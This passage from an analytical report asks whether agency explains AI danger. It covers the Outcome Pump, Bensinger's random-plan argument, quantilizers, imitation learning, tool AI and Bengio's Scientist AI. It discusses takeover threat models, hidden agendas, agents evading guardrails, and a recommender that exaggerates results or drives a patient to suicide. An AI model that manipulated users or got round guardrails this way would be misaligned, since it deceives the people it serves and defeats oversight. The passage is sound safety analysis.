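Which programs could meet also determined how fast replicators spread. When any two could meet, the number of rounds a replicator needed to take over half the soup was typically proportional to the logarithm of the soup's size. With perfect doubling, one copy would fill half of a soup of 131,072 programs in 16 rounds. On a grid of 240 by 135 programs, where each program could reach only two squares away, a replicator would need about 120 rounds to spread from one end to the other, even though this soup was much smaller.

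### Selection without foresight

Later replicators in these soups sometimes survived conditions that had stopped earlier ones. In one run, the first replicator couldn't tolerate zeros in the programs around it. Zeros then spread through the soup, and a new family of replicators eventually took over. In another experiment, which used the language Forth, successful replicators tended to begin with a long stretch of code that did nothing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this protected them, because starting a replicator partway through its working code usually caused an error. The padding also slowed copying, which limited how much was useful.

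A supporter of the optimisation explanation could say that this supports their view. When programs copy themselves with small errors and the copies that do worse are lost, that is a form of selection, and so of optimisation. Unlike AFL's selection, it favours survival itself. A weaker form of premise 2 might also hold, since the population adapts although no single program does.

This account fits the soups well, but not the Morris worm. The worm's copies were all the same, so there were no useful variants to select from, yet it still lasted a month.

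Biological pathogens combine both kinds of persistence, and they have done far more harm than any computer program. A virus uses a cell's machinery to make copies that infect other cells. It has no plan and no model of the world. Yet smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and the Black Death, which was bacterial, killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population. If premise 2 means that large and persistent harm requires something that plans, pathogens are a counterexample. If "a system that adapts" also includes an evolving population, the premise may be true of pathogens, but it no longer supports the conclusion that we should fear goals. Premise 3 would then be wrong, because the adaptation would come from selection.

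The best reply is that replicators can't foresee a countermeasure. A variant that survives it must already exist or appear before the last copies are gone. In David Gerrold's novel *When Harlie Was One* (1972), which Spafford describes, noise on a phone line changes a program called VIRUS so that its cure, VACCINE, stops working. In reality, noise would much more likely break such a program than improve it.

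The chance of a useful change depends on how many copies are made and how many changes have to happen together. Suppose copying garbles one byte in a million, and defeating a countermeasure requires one particular byte to take one particular new value. About one copy in 255 million will have that change. Six thousand worms would almost certainly include none, but a trillion copies would include about 3,900. If two such changes were needed at once, even a trillion copies would probably include none. But if the first change were useful by itself, copies with it could multiply until one of them also had the second, much as AFL finds a four-byte marker one byte at a time.

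That is why pathogens are more worrying than the Morris worm in this respect. One infected person can carry billions of virus particles, and bacteria have evolved resistance to many antibiotics. But large numbers don't guarantee that a resistant variant will appear. Smallpox infected people for many centuries without producing one that could survive the vaccination campaign, which eradicated it by 1980. An agent in the same position could have anticipated the campaign and prepared several changes at once, or interfered with vaccine production.

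## Random plans selected because they work

Evolving replicators get past an obstacle only if a suitable variant already exists or appears in time. A random generator could produce a whole plan for getting past it at once, if a test discarded every output except one that works. This is probably the strongest argument that agency is the wrong thing to worry about, because neither the generator nor the test has goals, yet together they could produce a plan as dangerous as any an agent might make.

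### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a non-sentient pocket device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the owner specifies heads and then tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads, because the device resets time whenever it lands tails.

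The owner can also make some outcomes more likely to trigger a reset than others. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails only 1% of the time, the odds shift from even to 99:1 in favour of tails. To get a lot of money out of a mysterious machine, the owner might set the chance of a reset at 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. Both amounts nearly always trigger a reset, but $100 is ten times as likely to avoid one.

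Now suppose the owner uses a wheelchair and their elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't process English, so the owner holds up a photo of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, far from the centre, so a reset is unlikely.

The device has an Emergency Regret Button for such cases. Any future in which the owner presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1, so the device should hardly ever do something the owner would regret. But as the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam falls from the sky and kills them.

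Yudkowsky then considers a fix in which the owner rules out futures that scatter the building over a large area. The mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He argues that people care about too many things for any short description of a wish to include them all. In a note added in 2024, he stresses that the example isn't about an AI.

That makes it more useful for testing the agency explanation. The device has no beliefs or plans and couldn't have predicted that its owner would reach for the button. Still, it causes harm even though a person is trying to stop it. According to premise 2, only a system that adapts to obstacles can do this reliably.

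The Regret Button still helps. Suppose the owner would press it after 999 of every 1,000 explosions, and something would prevent this after the other one. The device resets nearly all of those 999 futures, which makes explosions almost a thousand times rarer relative to ordinary rescues. But in most of the explosions that remain, the owner couldn't press the button.

The likelihood of the explosion also depends on the device's settings. Suppose that, without the device, a firefighter has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother to a spot 50 metres away, and an explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of throwing her 200 metres. If a future's chance of avoiding a reset is proportional to the distance, the explosion is four times as likely as the rescue to avoid one, but the rescue is still 250 times as likely to be the final outcome. If that chance doubles every ten metres, the explosion is 2¹⁵,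 or 32,768, times as likely to avoid a reset, which makes it about 33 times as likely as the rescue to be the final outcome. The story therefore works only if the chance of avoiding a reset rises steeply with distance. Otherwise, the device mostly produces ordinary events, because they were much more likely to begin with.

### Counting the selection in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) offers a measure of how hard a process selects. Rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst by whatever the process favours, and find the fraction *p* that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The optimisation power, in bits, is

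log₂(1/*p*).

An outcome in the top half is worth one bit, and an outcome in the top millionth is worth about 20.

The simplest filter makes *N* random draws and keeps the best. On average, a fraction 1/(*N* + 1) of all possible outcomes would be better than the one it keeps, so the filter achieves about log₂ *N* bits. A thousand draws give about 10 bits and a million give about 20. Each additional bit requires doubling the number of draws.

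One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. AFL shows why this matters. The JPEG it produced represents 192 bits of optimization if two dozen bytes had to be right, but the same number of runs would have given only about 28 bits if each had started from scratch. So log₂ *N* applies only to a generator that starts afresh each time.

The number of bits isn't a measure of danger, either. Yudkowsky mentions a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it takes just one bit. To work out the danger, we also need to know how likely a catastrophe was before the selection. If a filter keeps only successful draws, then

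P(catastrophe, given success) ≤ P(catastrophe) ÷ P(success),

where both probabilities on the right are for an unfiltered draw. This is true because catastrophic successes can't be more common than catastrophes. Filtering for heads, which come up half the time, can at most double the chance of anything else. A filter can make catastrophe likely only if the success it demands is about as rare as a catastrophe, or rarer.

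### A random plan for a very hard goal

Rob Bensinger (2023), in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, describes a filter of this kind. He thinks the danger of advanced AI lies in plans, by which he means sequences of actions that push the world towards a state that is hard enough to reach. He considers it a misconception that the danger comes from something murky about "agents" or self-awareness.

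Bensinger considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans that anyone could write in some formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

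He gives three reasons. First, a goal this hard usually requires a lot of new knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats, which is instrumental convergence applied to plans instead of agents. Third, people are both a resource and a threat, because a plan could use their bodies, food, water and air as materials, and they might build a rival AI that carries out a different plan.

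So Bensinger concludes, "The danger is in the cognitive work", meaning that it comes from the task and not from some special feature of an agent. He concedes that a few successful plans would be harmless, but thinks the vast majority wouldn't be.

A plan drawn without the filter would almost certainly achieve nothing. Most random strings break the rules of the language, and most of the rest would stop at once, loop or make some machine move slightly. Even a 60-character instruction with 10³⁰ possible wordings, like the one in the earlier calculation for random bytes, has only about a one in 10¹¹⁴ chance of being drawn at random, or about 380 bits. If a plan for whole-brain emulation were as likely to be drawn as that, which seems generous, the filter could raise the chance of catastrophe from practically zero to near certainty.

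The argument is also a problem for premise 4, that random programs don't adapt to obstacles, because a successful plan may not have to adapt. If engineers would cut the power at noon, a plan that needs power at noon would fail. Like Grace's household robot, a random plan has no process that looks for another route, but the filter has already discarded the plans that take a blocked route.

### How the weighting changes the result

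Whether most successful plans are deadly depends on how much weight each plan gets. Bensinger weights them by length. In the usual version of this weighting, each extra bit halves a plan's weight.

Take a plan that succeeds with probability *s*. Adding a step that seizes resources makes it *b* bits longer and raises the probability to *t*. Once the filter has removed the failures, the longer plan is more common than the shorter one only if

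*t*/*s* > 2ᵇ.

If the shorter plan works half the time, an extra step can at most double its chance of success, so adding a step that takes more than one bit to write makes the longer plan less common among the successes than the shorter one. But if the shorter plan works one time in a billion, a step that makes success nearly certain can take up to about 30 bits before the longer plan becomes the less common of the two.

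Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, which isn't much room for a step that seizes the world's resources. But there may be many ways to write such a step, and their weights add up. With a million equally long versions, each could be about 20 bits longer. So Bensinger's second reason is persuasive when the goal is almost hopeless without extra power, as his is. It would be much weaker for a plan to tidy a room.

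Weighting by length creates a problem for anyone who uses the argument against agency. A complete list of actions for building a brain emulator might run to millions of steps. A program that does experiments, predicts results and works out its own next step could be far shorter. If it is 1,000 bits shorter, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight. A random successful plan would therefore probably be such a program, and pressing the button would switch on an agent.

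Giving equal weight to every list of, say, a billion keystrokes wouldn't avoid this. A list could start by typing out a short program that builds and runs an agent, and the remaining keystrokes could then be almost anything that didn't interfere with it. A list that spells out every step of the project leaves far fewer keystrokes free, so many more of the successful lists would start an agent than spell out every step.

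Weighting plans by how likely a person is to write them could give a very different result. Bensinger agrees that people's plans aren't typical, because people share so many values and ways of thinking. He argues that current methods of building AI will produce systems more like randomly drawn plans than like a civilisation of brilliant humans, but the random-plan argument doesn't establish this separate claim. Developers adjust a network in many small steps, often starting with text that people wrote, rather than drawing a program at random from all those that would succeed. This may favour very different plans than weighting by length does.

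### Drawing a plan and carrying it out

A deadly plan harms nobody unless it is carried out, so Bensinger adds a button that carries it out. The button has to provide the laboratories, money, machines and perhaps people needed for every step, or at least enough of them to obtain the rest by following the plan. In this report's terms, the button provides access, and the filter provides capability by ensuring that the plan would work.

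So it seems a little misleading to attribute the danger to the cognitive work alone. Cutting a key that fits a bank vault takes skill, but the bank is in no danger until someone brings the key to the vault.

The gap between drawing a plan and carrying it out also gives people a chance to read it. Bensinger's set-up excludes this by assuming we know only that the plan would succeed. If the plan were a short list of actions, a reader might well notice the step that uses up the air. A program that decides on its steps as it goes would be much harder to check, and it is more likely to be drawn if short plans have the most weight.

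### Selecting less strongly

If a filter is dangerous because it selects so strongly, one remedy is to select less strongly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a way to do this, the quantilizer, designed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do in the situation, weighted by how likely a person is to do it. It ranks these actions by expected utility, the average score it predicts for each, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

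With *q* = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it turns into a maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest score. MIRI gives the example of a maximiser that is meant to make money on the stock market and doesn't consider whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer based on human traders would seldom cause a crash if human traders very seldom do, provided *q* isn't too small.

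Taylor shows that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. According to MIRI, choosing from the top 10% of actions multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100.

The proof is short. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction *q* and scales up the rest until the probabilities sum to 1. No action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/*q*, so

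*Q*(*a*) ≤ *P*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm from action *a*, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The designers don't have to identify harmful actions, such as ones that would blow up a gas main, as long as those actions are rare enough in the base distribution.

Suppose an action drawn from the base distribution has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The table gives the limit for different values of *q*.

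| Fraction *q* | Bits of selection, log₂(1/*q*) | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | One in a billion |
| One in ten | 3.3 | One in 100 million |
| One in a thousand | 10 | One in a million |
| One in a million | 20 | One in a thousand |
| One in a billion | 30 | No limit |

Each bit of selection at most doubles the risk. The risk reaches this limit only if every catastrophic action scores in the top fraction. If catastrophic actions are as common there as elsewhere, the risk stays at one in a billion, and if they are less common there, it falls.

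The risk from keeping the best of *N* random draws is limited in the same way. The best draw can be catastrophic only if at least one of the draws is, and the chance of that is at most *N* times the chance for a single draw. So adding a modest filter to a very safe random generator doesn't make it much more dangerous. But Bensinger's filter selects for something a random string would almost never achieve. After a few hundred bits of selection, *N* is so large that the limit is useless.

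### Where the guarantee runs out

Taylor's guarantee covers a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a system makes three choices in a row, each time from the top thousandth. It can make a particular sequence of actions 1,000³, or a billion, times as likely as in the base distribution. If only that sequence causes a catastrophe, a one-in-a-billion risk could become a certainty.

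The problem is much smaller if each choice causes its own harm and the total harm is the sum. Each choice then has at most 1,000 times its usual expected harm, and so does the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by making a similar assumption about harm. It also gives an efficient way to calculate what the system should do.

The choice of base distribution matters even more. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) assumes that designers may forget to penalise some failures in the score, but not those they often commit themselves. This seems reasonable for accidents that everyone recognises, but less so for harmful habits that people hardly notice. If traders often take a hidden risk that raises their profits, and the score counts only profits, a quantilizer will take that risk even more often than they do.

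MIRI mentions a further difficulty with ordinary actions that tend to turn out very well or very badly. Even if the good and bad results roughly cancel out in the base distribution, the expected harm is already large. A quantilizer could multiply that harm by 1/*q* and still satisfy the guarantee, which doesn't ensure that the benefits are multiplied too.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers how to build one of these systems from a language model trained on human writing. The user asks the model how a good and extremely capable person would do some task, collects 1/*q* answers and keeps the best. This takes a lot of computing power, because 10 bits of selection require about 1,000 answers and 20 bits require about a million. A larger model might be a better use of the same computing power.

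The method also trades safety for power. A single answer from the model is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, and picking the best of more answers makes both more likely. The best of a great many answers might come from the model imitating a biologist cleverer than any now alive, or imitating a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a biologist. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing adds danger about as fast as it adds power.

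A commenter on the post replied that quantilizers aren't meant to be safer than the model they start from, only safer than systems that don't start from such a model. This seems right, and it fits the mathematics, which compares the quantilizer with its base distribution and gives no guarantee of safety if that distribution is dangerous. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum where much of this work appeared, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

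Taylor's design shows that a program can pursue a goal and still have a limit on how dangerous it is. A quantilizer predicts the effects of its actions and ranks them by a score, so it is an agent, or close to one, by the definition used here. If it makes one choice with *q* set to one in ten, it can be at most ten times as dangerous as the people it imitates. Systems that aim only for a "good enough" result might get one by building a maximiser, a well-known problem that MIRI suggests a quantilizer could also avoid. If the people it imitates rarely build maximisers, the quantilizer will rarely build one either.

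### Plans that a person might have written

Human-like plans may escape Bensinger's argument. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend a claim of this kind about AI systems trained only to imitate people. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should be better than that.

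They then answer six arguments to the contrary. Most of these suggest that some part of the imitator could hijack the rest. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, is that predicting people really well requires deciding what to pay attention to. The part of the system that decides this would have the goal of predicting accurately, and it could pursue that goal better if it first took over the world.

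Cohen and Hutter reply that this part of the system wouldn't believe it could affect the world. So far, its decisions have visibly affected only the calculation that contains them. A simple model limited to those effects explains its past as well as a complicated one in which its decisions also affect a computer on Earth. The part should therefore favour the simple model, which gives it no reason to look for a way out. They add that making one accurate prediction is a short-term goal, which weakens the usual reasons for seeking power.

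The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a stranger argument. A good predictor considers many explanations of its data, including that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting the data. These beings might copy human behaviour faithfully for a while, then insert a well-timed "mistake" that lets them take control of our world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the explanation is simpler without the beings, so a good predictor should prefer to leave them out. Christiano thinks only that his argument may be correct.

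Bensinger disagrees about what a good imitator would be like. He says a program can predict people without being a person, just as it can predict clouds without being a cloud. If imitators ever become capable enough to build a whole-brain emulation, he expects most of them to be strange optimisation processes that happen to be good at imitation.

Cohen and Hutter seem to have the stronger argument as long as the system only imitates people and nobody filters its output. If it still behaves like a human, its internal workings matter less. But no human has ever invented fast whole-brain emulation, so a faithful imitation of one person probably wouldn't invent it either. Getting that result would require filtering many imitations for success or training the system further towards success, and in both cases the output would no longer be a typical sample of what people do.

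The danger of selecting plans because they work depends on how hard the task is for people. Suppose a person attempting a task succeeds one time in a million and causes a catastrophe one time in a billion. By the formula for filters, a successful attempt has at most a one in a thousand chance of being catastrophic. If we selected among random strings instead, success at the same task might take hundreds of bits of selection, and the formula would give no useful limit. Starting from human plans helps a lot because good results are much less rare among them. But if nobody has ever succeeded at a task, we don't know the chance of success and can't calculate the limit.

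### A filter that tests for safety too

Bensinger thinks some successful plans are harmless, so an obvious fix is to make the filter reject the others. He says people would need a way to draw from a much narrower set of plans that are powerful enough to succeed but far less dangerous.

If the filter were perfect, selecting for safety would take few extra bits. If only one successful plan in a million is safe, selecting a safe one takes about 20 bits, compared with the 380 or more it took to find a successful plan.

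A test with even a small error rate is much less useful. Suppose every safe plan passes, but so does one deadly plan in 1,000. Then out of every million successful plans, the one safe plan passes along with about 1,000 deadly ones. For a passing plan to be as likely safe as deadly, only one deadly plan in a million could pass.

The Outcome Pump shows how a safety test might fail. The owner's rule against exploding the building was a safety test, and the fall from the window passed it. The Regret Button was a better test because it was meant to cover anything the owner disliked, but it tested only whether the owner had pressed it. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. That may not be true of every wish. A wish for the coin to come up heads is presumably safe enough, because half of all ordinary futures satisfy it.

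Errors in the test for success have the opposite effect. If the chance of drawing a successful plan is one in 10¹¹⁴, and the test mistakenly approves one in a trillion failed plans, then almost every plan it approves is a failure. The Outcome Pump has a similar limit. If its owner asks for something too unlikely, the machine breaks down before the outcome occurs. A blind generator with a slightly unreliable test would therefore be fairly safe, but only because it would almost never select a plan that works.

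### What it takes to find such a plan

A blind generator couldn't find Bensinger's plan even with a perfect filter. At 380 bits, a million machines each making a billion tries a second would take about 10⁹² years. A practical search would have to build on partial successes, as AFL does, or use knowledge of which plans are promising.

The filter is at least as hard to build, since it has to establish that a plan would work before anyone commits to it. The Outcome Pump does this with a time machine. AFL runs each file and checks the result, but nobody can reset the world after a failed plan, and people who noticed the first few attempts would try to prevent the next. The alternative is to predict what each plan would do, which takes a world model good enough to include the engineers who might cut the power at noon. A search that uses such a model is the kind of optimisation that most worried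 Byrnes.

Suppose someone built such a filter, connected it to machines that carry out the winning plan, and had it choose a new plan whenever circumstances changed. The whole system would be an agent by the definition used here, even though it might consist only of a random generator, a program that makes predictions and a rule for picking the highest score. Bensinger is right that an agent need not be mysterious, but that doesn't make agency less relevant to the danger.

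The Outcome Pump is harder to classify. It seems to pass the test in *Discovering Agents*, because it would bring about different events if their effects on the mother's distance from the building were different. But it predicts nothing, so it doesn't choose events for their *expected* effects. It is the best example of extreme danger without an agent, although it is hypothetical because it requires a time machine.

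If the system has no machines to carry out the winning plan and only prints it for a person to read, it is a tool. A person who follows the printed plan without understanding it still executes it, just as pressing Bensinger's button would.

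## Capable systems built without goals

If agency is what makes programs dangerous, an obvious remedy is to build very capable systems without it. People could ask such a system for a new drug or a better power grid, and it would answer without having any plans of its own. Such a system would also be a good test of the agency explanation. It would be far more capable than a fuzzer but, if its designers succeeded, no more motivated to stay switched on. If it were still dangerous, agency couldn't be the whole explanation.

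### A map that doesn't drive

Holden Karnofsky made a well-known case for this remedy in 2012, when he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. One of his reasons for not recommending donations to the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, was that it neglected the difference between tools and agents.

Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the choice to the user. It has no goal that would be served by tricking anyone into taking that route.

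According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. He thought that programmers could separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, and that people should expect the same of a program much more intelligent than they are.

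*Tools versus agents*, a forum post about his proposal, gives an example of how the second step can change the outcome. A system asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the first plan scores higher, an agent carries it out, whereas a tool displays both plans and its user will presumably pick the second.

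Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued some years earlier that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. Good answers are very rare among possible outputs, so something must steer the system towards them. Karnofsky found this vague and said it didn't explain why a powerful search couldn't run as a tool. AFL is evidence for Karnofsky's view, since it finds extremely rare files without pursuing anything outside the computer.

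Yudkowsky's reply to the 2012 critique was stronger. He argued that "just show people the plan" is easy to say in English but hard to program. The program would have to work out what its user wants, predict the world, search through more plans than it could check one by one, and then explain its choice. A route is easy to explain because it fits on a map, but a chess computer's reason for moving a pawn may be a tree of billions of positions. If a program predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check.

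The designers could tell the program to prefer plans that people understand, but then it also optimises how its plans affect the people who read them. Yudkowsky gives an example, borrowed from one of his readers, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain and close, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

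A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reprints this part of the critique for discussion, noted that whether this can happen depends on what the program predicts. The program could predict the results of people carrying out an action, or the results of displaying that action as its answer. Suppose that treatment A cures 90% of the people who take it, but only 10% of patients follow a recommendation to take it. Treatment B cures 40%, and 80% follow the recommendation. If the program predicts the results of taking each treatment, A is better, at 90% to 40%. If it predicts the results of recommending each one, B is better, at 32% to 9%, and the program might achieve an even higher cure rate by exaggerating how well B works.

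A program that makes the second kind of prediction chooses its words for their effect on people. It is an agent by the definition used here, even if it can only display text and its designers call it a tool. Designers who want a tool have to make sure the program doesn't make this kind of prediction.

### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed recent proposal for a system without goals, and it tries to settle such questions in advance. It calls the system the Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who wants only to understand the world. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and a pioneer of modern AI, launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea.

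The proposal starts from an analysis of what makes an agent dangerous. Bengio and colleagues name three components, each of which comes in degrees:

- *Affordances* are the actions available to a system, which is close to what access means here. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but can't act on the world at all.
- *Intelligence* covers knowledge, learning and reasoning, and is close to capability.
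- *Goal-directedness* means preferring one state of the world to another when nothing in the evidence requires it.

They argue that a system needs intelligence, affordances and goals to escape human control, so taking away any one of them would prevent most such risks. Like Carlsmith, they don't claim that only agency matters. Goals are the easiest of the three for a useful system to do without, since a system with no intelligence is no help and one with no affordances can't even answer a question. They remove the goals and also restrict the affordances, in case one of the two measures fails.

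Their definition of a goal is stricter than it may look. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A weather program that learns to give accurate probabilities has none, even though its training rewards it for accuracy. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance of rain. Under the usual scoring rule, a program that reports a probability *q* gets an average score of

0.7 × ln *q* + 0.3 × ln(1 − *q*),

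which is highest when *q* is 0.7. The program can't gain by leaning either way. But if its trainers count every rainy day twice, the best report rises to 1.4/1.7, or about 82%. For Bengio and colleagues, the program now has a preference, because something other than the evidence has tilted its answers.

The Scientist AI has two parts. The first is a world model that writes down theories of what causes what, and weights each by how well it fits the data and how short it is. As in Bensinger's weighting of plans, each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight. The second part, the inference machine, takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y* and estimates the probability that *Y* is true. In principle it does this by averaging over all the theories *T*:

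P(*Y* | *X*, data) = Σ P(*T* | data) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*).

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one takes two more bits to write. The shorter theory gets 80% of the weight and the longer one 20%. If the shorter theory predicts that a new chemical process is harmless, while the longer one gives it a 90% chance of poisoning a river, the machine should report a risk of 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. A system that used only the shorter theory would report no risk.

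One reason to separate the world model from the inference machine is that describing how something works can be much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. Once the world model has the rules, it can generate as many practice examples as the inference machine needs, much as AlphaGo learned from games it played against itself.

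The other reason concerns honesty. A language model learns to predict what people write, and people make mistakes and tell lies. If someone has written that AI will never surpass humans, the Scientist AI should treat the fact that they wrote it as an observation and look for its causes. The claim may be true, or the writer may be mistaken or trying to persuade somebody. The user can then ask how likely the claim is to be true, rather than how likely a person is to write it.

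This is still a research plan. Averaging over every theory would take far too long, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the answer. When Bengio and colleagues wrote the paper, researchers had tried the training methods only on short theories in particular fields, with much smaller networks than leading AI systems use. Nobody had shown that the methods would work for a model of the whole world.

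### Why it shouldn't have hidden goals

A system might still acquire goals that its designers didn't intend. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons not to expect this, some more convincing than others.

They start with training, in which the system learns from a fixed set of data by changing only its own internal settings. Nothing it does to the outside world can improve its score, so training never rewards it for influencing events. This seems to be their best reason. It resembles the reply Cohen and Hutter gave for imitators, and Michael Cohen worked on both papers.

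They also want every question to have exactly one correct answer, because a system with several equally good answers could choose among them for some other purpose. Self-fulfilling forecasts are the main difficulty. Suppose a system forecasts a 5% chance that a bank will collapse, customers stay calm, and the chance is 5%. If it instead forecasts 90%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system will give.

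They propose asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That question has one answer, and the system can't affect it by answering. But the answer may stop being accurate once people read it. If the bank's chance of collapse is 30% as long as nobody sees a forecast, publishing "30%" might start a panic that raises it to 60%. This approach gives up some accuracy to avoid a forecaster that steers events. They suggest that a second copy of the system could check whether publishing the first copy's answer would do harm.

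The training objective also doesn't determine the answer to a contradictory question. The probability of *Y* given *X* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *X*, which is zero divided by zero if *X* is impossible. The system must therefore detect and reject such questions.

The Scientist AI would have no memory from one question to the next and would give identical answers to identical questions. An agent, by contrast, has to keep track of its goal and its situation.

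The last reason is that theories with hidden agendas are longer. Ten extra bits cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. But, as with Bensinger's plans, the weights of different versions add up. If all 1,024 ten-bit additions encoded some agenda, together they would weigh as much as the original theory. So the argument works only if agendas are rare among the possible additions, as well as long. They probably are rare, since most random additions to a theory would do nothing or break it.

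The penalty for length also applies only to the theories that the world model writes down, not directly to the neural network that answers the questions. Bengio and colleagues reply that the network never has quite enough computing power, so any it used to plan a takeover would make its other predictions worse, and training would discourage that. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how training will turn out. They acknowledge that hidden agendas need more research, so their claim elsewhere in the paper that the system is "safe by design" is premature.

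### Agents may simply be more useful

Even if the Scientist AI works as planned, people may not want it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools. They would be worth more to their owners, because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. They would also become more intelligent, because learning and thinking involve choosing actions, such as which data to collect and which calculation to do next.

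The first point had already come up in the debate over Karnofsky's proposal, where Yudkowsky noted that a computer moves data around in memory without its user's approval, and a car adjusts the fuel mix without the driver's. Trading programs that act within microseconds would be useless if a person had to approve every order. People tend to notice software that communicates with them, which may be why tools look like the normal case.

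A faulty cable illustrates the second point. Suppose the cable has a million test points and a single fault, and a test at any point reveals on which side of it the fault lies. A system that chooses its own tests can start in the middle, rule out half the cable and repeat, so it needs about 20 tests. A system that receives the results in random order can't pinpoint the fault until it has results from the closest point on each side, which takes about 670,000 tests on average.

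*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. That description doesn't mention goals, but the paper's routes to superintelligence often involve agents. One of the four is a large collective of AI systems working together. The paper also suggests that developers who run out of good training data could have agents generate more by interacting with simulations and the real world. So even if capability and agency are separate ideas, adding agency may still be the easiest way to increase capability.

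Only some of their examples of what AI has already done favor agents over tools. They mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. A tool could in principle deliver those, because a proof is useful as soon as someone has it. They also mention a system that rewrote a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks. That kind of work normally means running the code, seeing what fails and trying again, and a system that had to hand each step to a person would be much slower.

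The best reply to Gwern's second point is that a system can choose tests without carrying them out. Bengio and colleagues propose a generator that suggests experiments according to how much each would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. With two equally likely theories, an experiment yields one bit of information if they predict opposite results and none if they predict the same result. People then decide whether to run the experiment. For the cable, such a system would suggest the same 20 tests as an agent.

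But a program that picks experiments for the information they will produce is choosing actions for their expected effect, which is most of the definition of an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information. They would rule this out by excluding such actions and having the system treat its own calculations as outside the world it is modelling. Even with these limits, the system would be closer to an agent than the rest of the Scientist AI, but its job would be very narrow and a person would carry out its choices.

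The point about economic value is harder to answer. Karnofsky replied to the argument that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals by saying that this calls for security measures against reckless programmers. That seems fair, but it implies that tools won't make the world safe if other people are building agents. Many readers who commented on his objection were certain that other people would build them.

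Bengio and colleagues accept that people may build powerful agents anyway, so they also propose the Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set limit. That limit has to be very strict for an agent that acts often. If the limit is a one in a million chance of catastrophe per action, an agent that takes a million independent actions at that limit has about a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

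They add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, or the agent may find a way round it. This makes Gwern's second point more serious than his first, because a guardrail could keep up with agents that are only more profitable, but would tend to fall behind agents that also learn faster, when people need it most.

### A script for paperclips

A further objection is that a few lines of code can turn a system without goals into an agent. In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent share the difficult first step and differ only in the short final one, so a programmer who leaves out the agency can easily put it back. Bengio and colleagues say the same of their Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent with some goal would do, carry out the answer and feed in what happened next.

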